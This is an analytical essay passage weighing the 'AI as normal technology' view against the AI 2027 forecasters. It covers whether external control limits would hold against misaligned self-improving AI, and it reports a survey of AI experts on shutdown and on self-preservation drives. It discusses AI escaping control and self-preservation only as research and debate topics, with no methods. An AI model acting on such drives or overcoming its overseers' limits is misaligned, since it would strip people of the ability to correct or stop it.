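The two sides' claims about whether external limits will hold concern the same limits and the same kind of system. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly extend their argument to AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project expects such AI to overcome the limits unless it is aligned. If somebody built a misaligned system of this kind, at most one side could be right about whether the limits would hold.

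Chalmers suggests testing whether a narrower question underlies a bigger one by imagining that people had settled the narrower one. If both sides became convinced that the limits would hold, the AI Futures Project would have little reason to say that control without alignment must eventually fail. If they instead became convinced that the limits would break, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up their claim that people can limit the harm from any kind of misaligned AI they might face. Either conclusion would end most of the argument, whatever anyone meant by "control".

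The two sides disagree less than they may seem to. The AI Futures Project accepts that external limits might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak, and Kapoor and Narayanan now say that controlling more capable agents will take further investment. So both sides expect the limits to become harder to maintain as AI improves. But Kapoor and Narayanan haven't named a level of capability at which investment would stop being enough, and the AI Futures Project hasn't said exactly how far above human level AI would have to be for the limits to fail.

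### Before or after deployment

"Deployment", like "control", can mean more than one thing. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. If deployment includes use by a company's own engineers, even *AI 2027* is largely about deployment, because the danger in that story grows while a company uses AI for its own research. If deployment means releasing a model to customers, the two sides disagreed about when harm could start.

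In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had neglected risks that arise before wide deployment, which removed part of that disagreement. They had already moved partly toward this view in the joint text of November 2025, where they agreed that rapid improvement of AI in secret could be catastrophic. This suggests they already accepted that harm could begin before a release.

The two sides still disagree about how much of the danger arises before release. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive events to happen inside AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan now take accidents there seriously, but they don't expect AI research inside those companies to produce a superintelligence.

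### Slow institutions and fast adopters

Suppose 1,000 organisations want a new kind of AI agent. Ten adopt it within a month, and the other 990 take ten years. An economist interested in jobs would look mainly at the 990 and call adoption slow, while someone worried about what the most advanced agents might do would look at the ten. Both would be right about the same figures. Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of slow adoption, such as hospitals and courts, resemble the 990. The AI Futures Project says the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

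This difference in scope explains part of the disagreement, but the two sides also make different forecasts. These forecasts are easy to miss because normal-technology writers often describe what institutions could do rather than what they will do. In May 2026, for example, Kapoor and Narayanan warned that unless policymakers improved, they would take harsher and less effective measures, which someone who expects institutions to fail could also believe.

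The 2025 essay did, however, forecast a median outcome in which people and organisations mainly stay in control, which would require institutions to do reasonably well. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to reach superintelligence first and then use it to get past slow bureaucracies. We can't tell from the laws passed so far who is right, because many of the most relevant ones have yet to take effect.

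### Critical systems

Chalmers points out that people can also agree only verbally, when they accept the same sentence but understand it differently. The agreement about critical systems is therefore worth testing in the same way as the disagreements.

The two sides' agreement in the joint text mostly holds if one replaces "control" with "run without a person in charge". The heading says, without any time limit, that AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems. The paragraph below it is narrower, and says that people should not let *current* AI control such systems autonomously.

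The joint text is less clear about borderline cases, so two people could sign it and still disagree about whether someone had broken its rule. Suppose an official asks a chatbot what tariff to charge on a country's goods and uses the number it gives. Going by the text's heading, the AI has arguably made an important decision, but going by the paragraph, it probably hasn't acted autonomously, because the official could have ignored the number.

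The agreement may also be temporary, since only the *AI 2027* authors can easily imagine handing such responsibilities to AI one day.

### Talking past each other

Narayanan and Kapoor think these arguments are so frustrating because the two sides hold different worldviews. They said their 2025 essay had the unusual goal of "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of interpreting evidence that support one another. They say their own thesis, like the opposing one, seems almost tautological to people who already accept it.

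Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from their talks with the *AI 2027* team, who often asked them what the world would look like in 2027. When they answered that it would look much like 2025, the team asked about 2035 or 2045, and saw the lack of concrete scenarios as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that writing such scenarios is meaningful only within the other worldview.

Narayanan and Kapoor felt that Scott Alexander's reply to their essay "mostly talks past us", and they declined to answer it point by point because they would probably talk past him too. Their best example is the argument about whether AI can forecast elections much better than trained people. Alexander had pointed out that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to produce perfect forecasters. This baffled Narayanan and Kapoor, who counted what people can do with their tools, including AI,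 as human ability. They asked whether he thought they were claiming that a time traveller from the savanna could predict an election.

Following Chalmers's test, we can drop the phrase "human ability" and ask whether AI working alone would clearly beat a trained team that was allowed to use simple software. Both sides can understand this question and would probably answer it differently, and a forecasting tournament could help settle it. If the team could use the best available AI, it could always copy the AI's forecasts, so it would lose only if it made them worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would then be much safer but much less interesting. Their original wording mentioned "simple automated tools", and Alexander quoted it, so the two sides already had the basis for a shared question.

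*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to sharing that wish. That wish may well explain some of the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence about whether external limits will hold.

### Kuhn and the joint text

The idea that rival worldviews have their own vocabularies is best known from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn argued that scientists on either side of a revolution often use the same words for different concepts, and also disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a good answer. For example, mass can be converted into energy in Einstein's physics but not in Newton's. Kuhn called such theories "incommensurable", meaning that no neutral language exists in which people could compare them point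 by point. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", a word Kuhn made famous.

In the strongest version of this idea, the two sides can't contradict each other because they are never talking about the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor can't mean that, since they say that worldviews can be "mutually contradictory". Kuhn also thought that incommensurable theories could be compared. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable, but we can still see that the diagonal is longer. Kuhn thought that people could learn a rival theory's language, much as translators do.

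The joint text is good evidence that both sides can do this. It defines "strong AGI" because people had meant different things by the term, which had caused substantial confusion. It then lists 11 points of agreement and describes many of the remaining disagreements in words that everyone in the group could accept. Writing it took some effort. Carlini, who had written neither of the rival texts, brought the group together and wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, who rewrote it several times. Narayanan and Kapoor also reported taking part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year, and said that speaking live makes it much easier for people to understand each other. So the barrier to understanding seems real but fairly low, at least for people willing to spend the time.

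Even so, part of the joint text may be agreement in wording only. It opens by saying that before strong AGI, AI will be "a normal technology". There, the phrase mostly describes how AI will behave for a while, spreading gradually and working mainly as a tool. A footnote adds that the *AI 2027* side thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase differently. They had explained two months earlier that they don't sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones, which is why their title has no "a". They meant that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. The two sides agree about a good deal of the near future, but the *AI 2027* side has conceded less than the wording suggests, because it hasn't adopted Narayanan and Kapoor's framework.

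The claims that make up the normal-technology worldview also don't seem so tightly connected, although Narayanan and Kapoor warned that anyone who mixed the two worldviews might end up with an inconsistent "hodgepodge". They accept that a reader can take their economic argument without their safety argument, as Thompson roughly did. After the 2026 incidents, they corrected some of their own claims and kept most of the rest. If they can revise the worldview one claim at a time, others can test it that way too.

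### Field's survey of AI experts

A few well-known writers may not be typical of people who work on AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a similar division among experts more widely. Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These five had the strongest correlations:

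| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
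| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the top three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this cluster the "controllable tool" view. The bottom two statements belong to the "uncontrollable agent" view. Experts with the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner.

The answers within each cluster are less closely related than the clusters' names suggest. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The clusters also group answers rather than people, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Since 43% of the experts thought people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

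Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The figures for safety researchers are especially uncertain because these researchers made up only 9% of the sample, most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, and all nine of their average scores match what a group of seven people would produce. The survey also came out in February 2025, before *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology", and well before the incidents of 2026.

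Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. About 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people), 15% thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

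The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field tried to change the experts' minds by randomly giving each of them one of four short texts. One was by Stuart Russell, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity explains the experts' views. Unfamiliarity can't explain Narayanan and Kapoor's views, since they have debated safety researchers repeatedly. They also don't fit the tool cluster very well, because they call AI a tool but want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

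The survey's wording has the same problem as the public debate. Field defined AGI for the experts as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. But the statement about turning AI off mentions only "our AIs" and doesn't say who would have to do it. An engineer thinking of a chatbot on a company's own computers could agree while a safety researcher thinking of a superintelligence disagreed, without contradicting each other. The survey can't show how much of the difference in their answers comes from picturing different machines.
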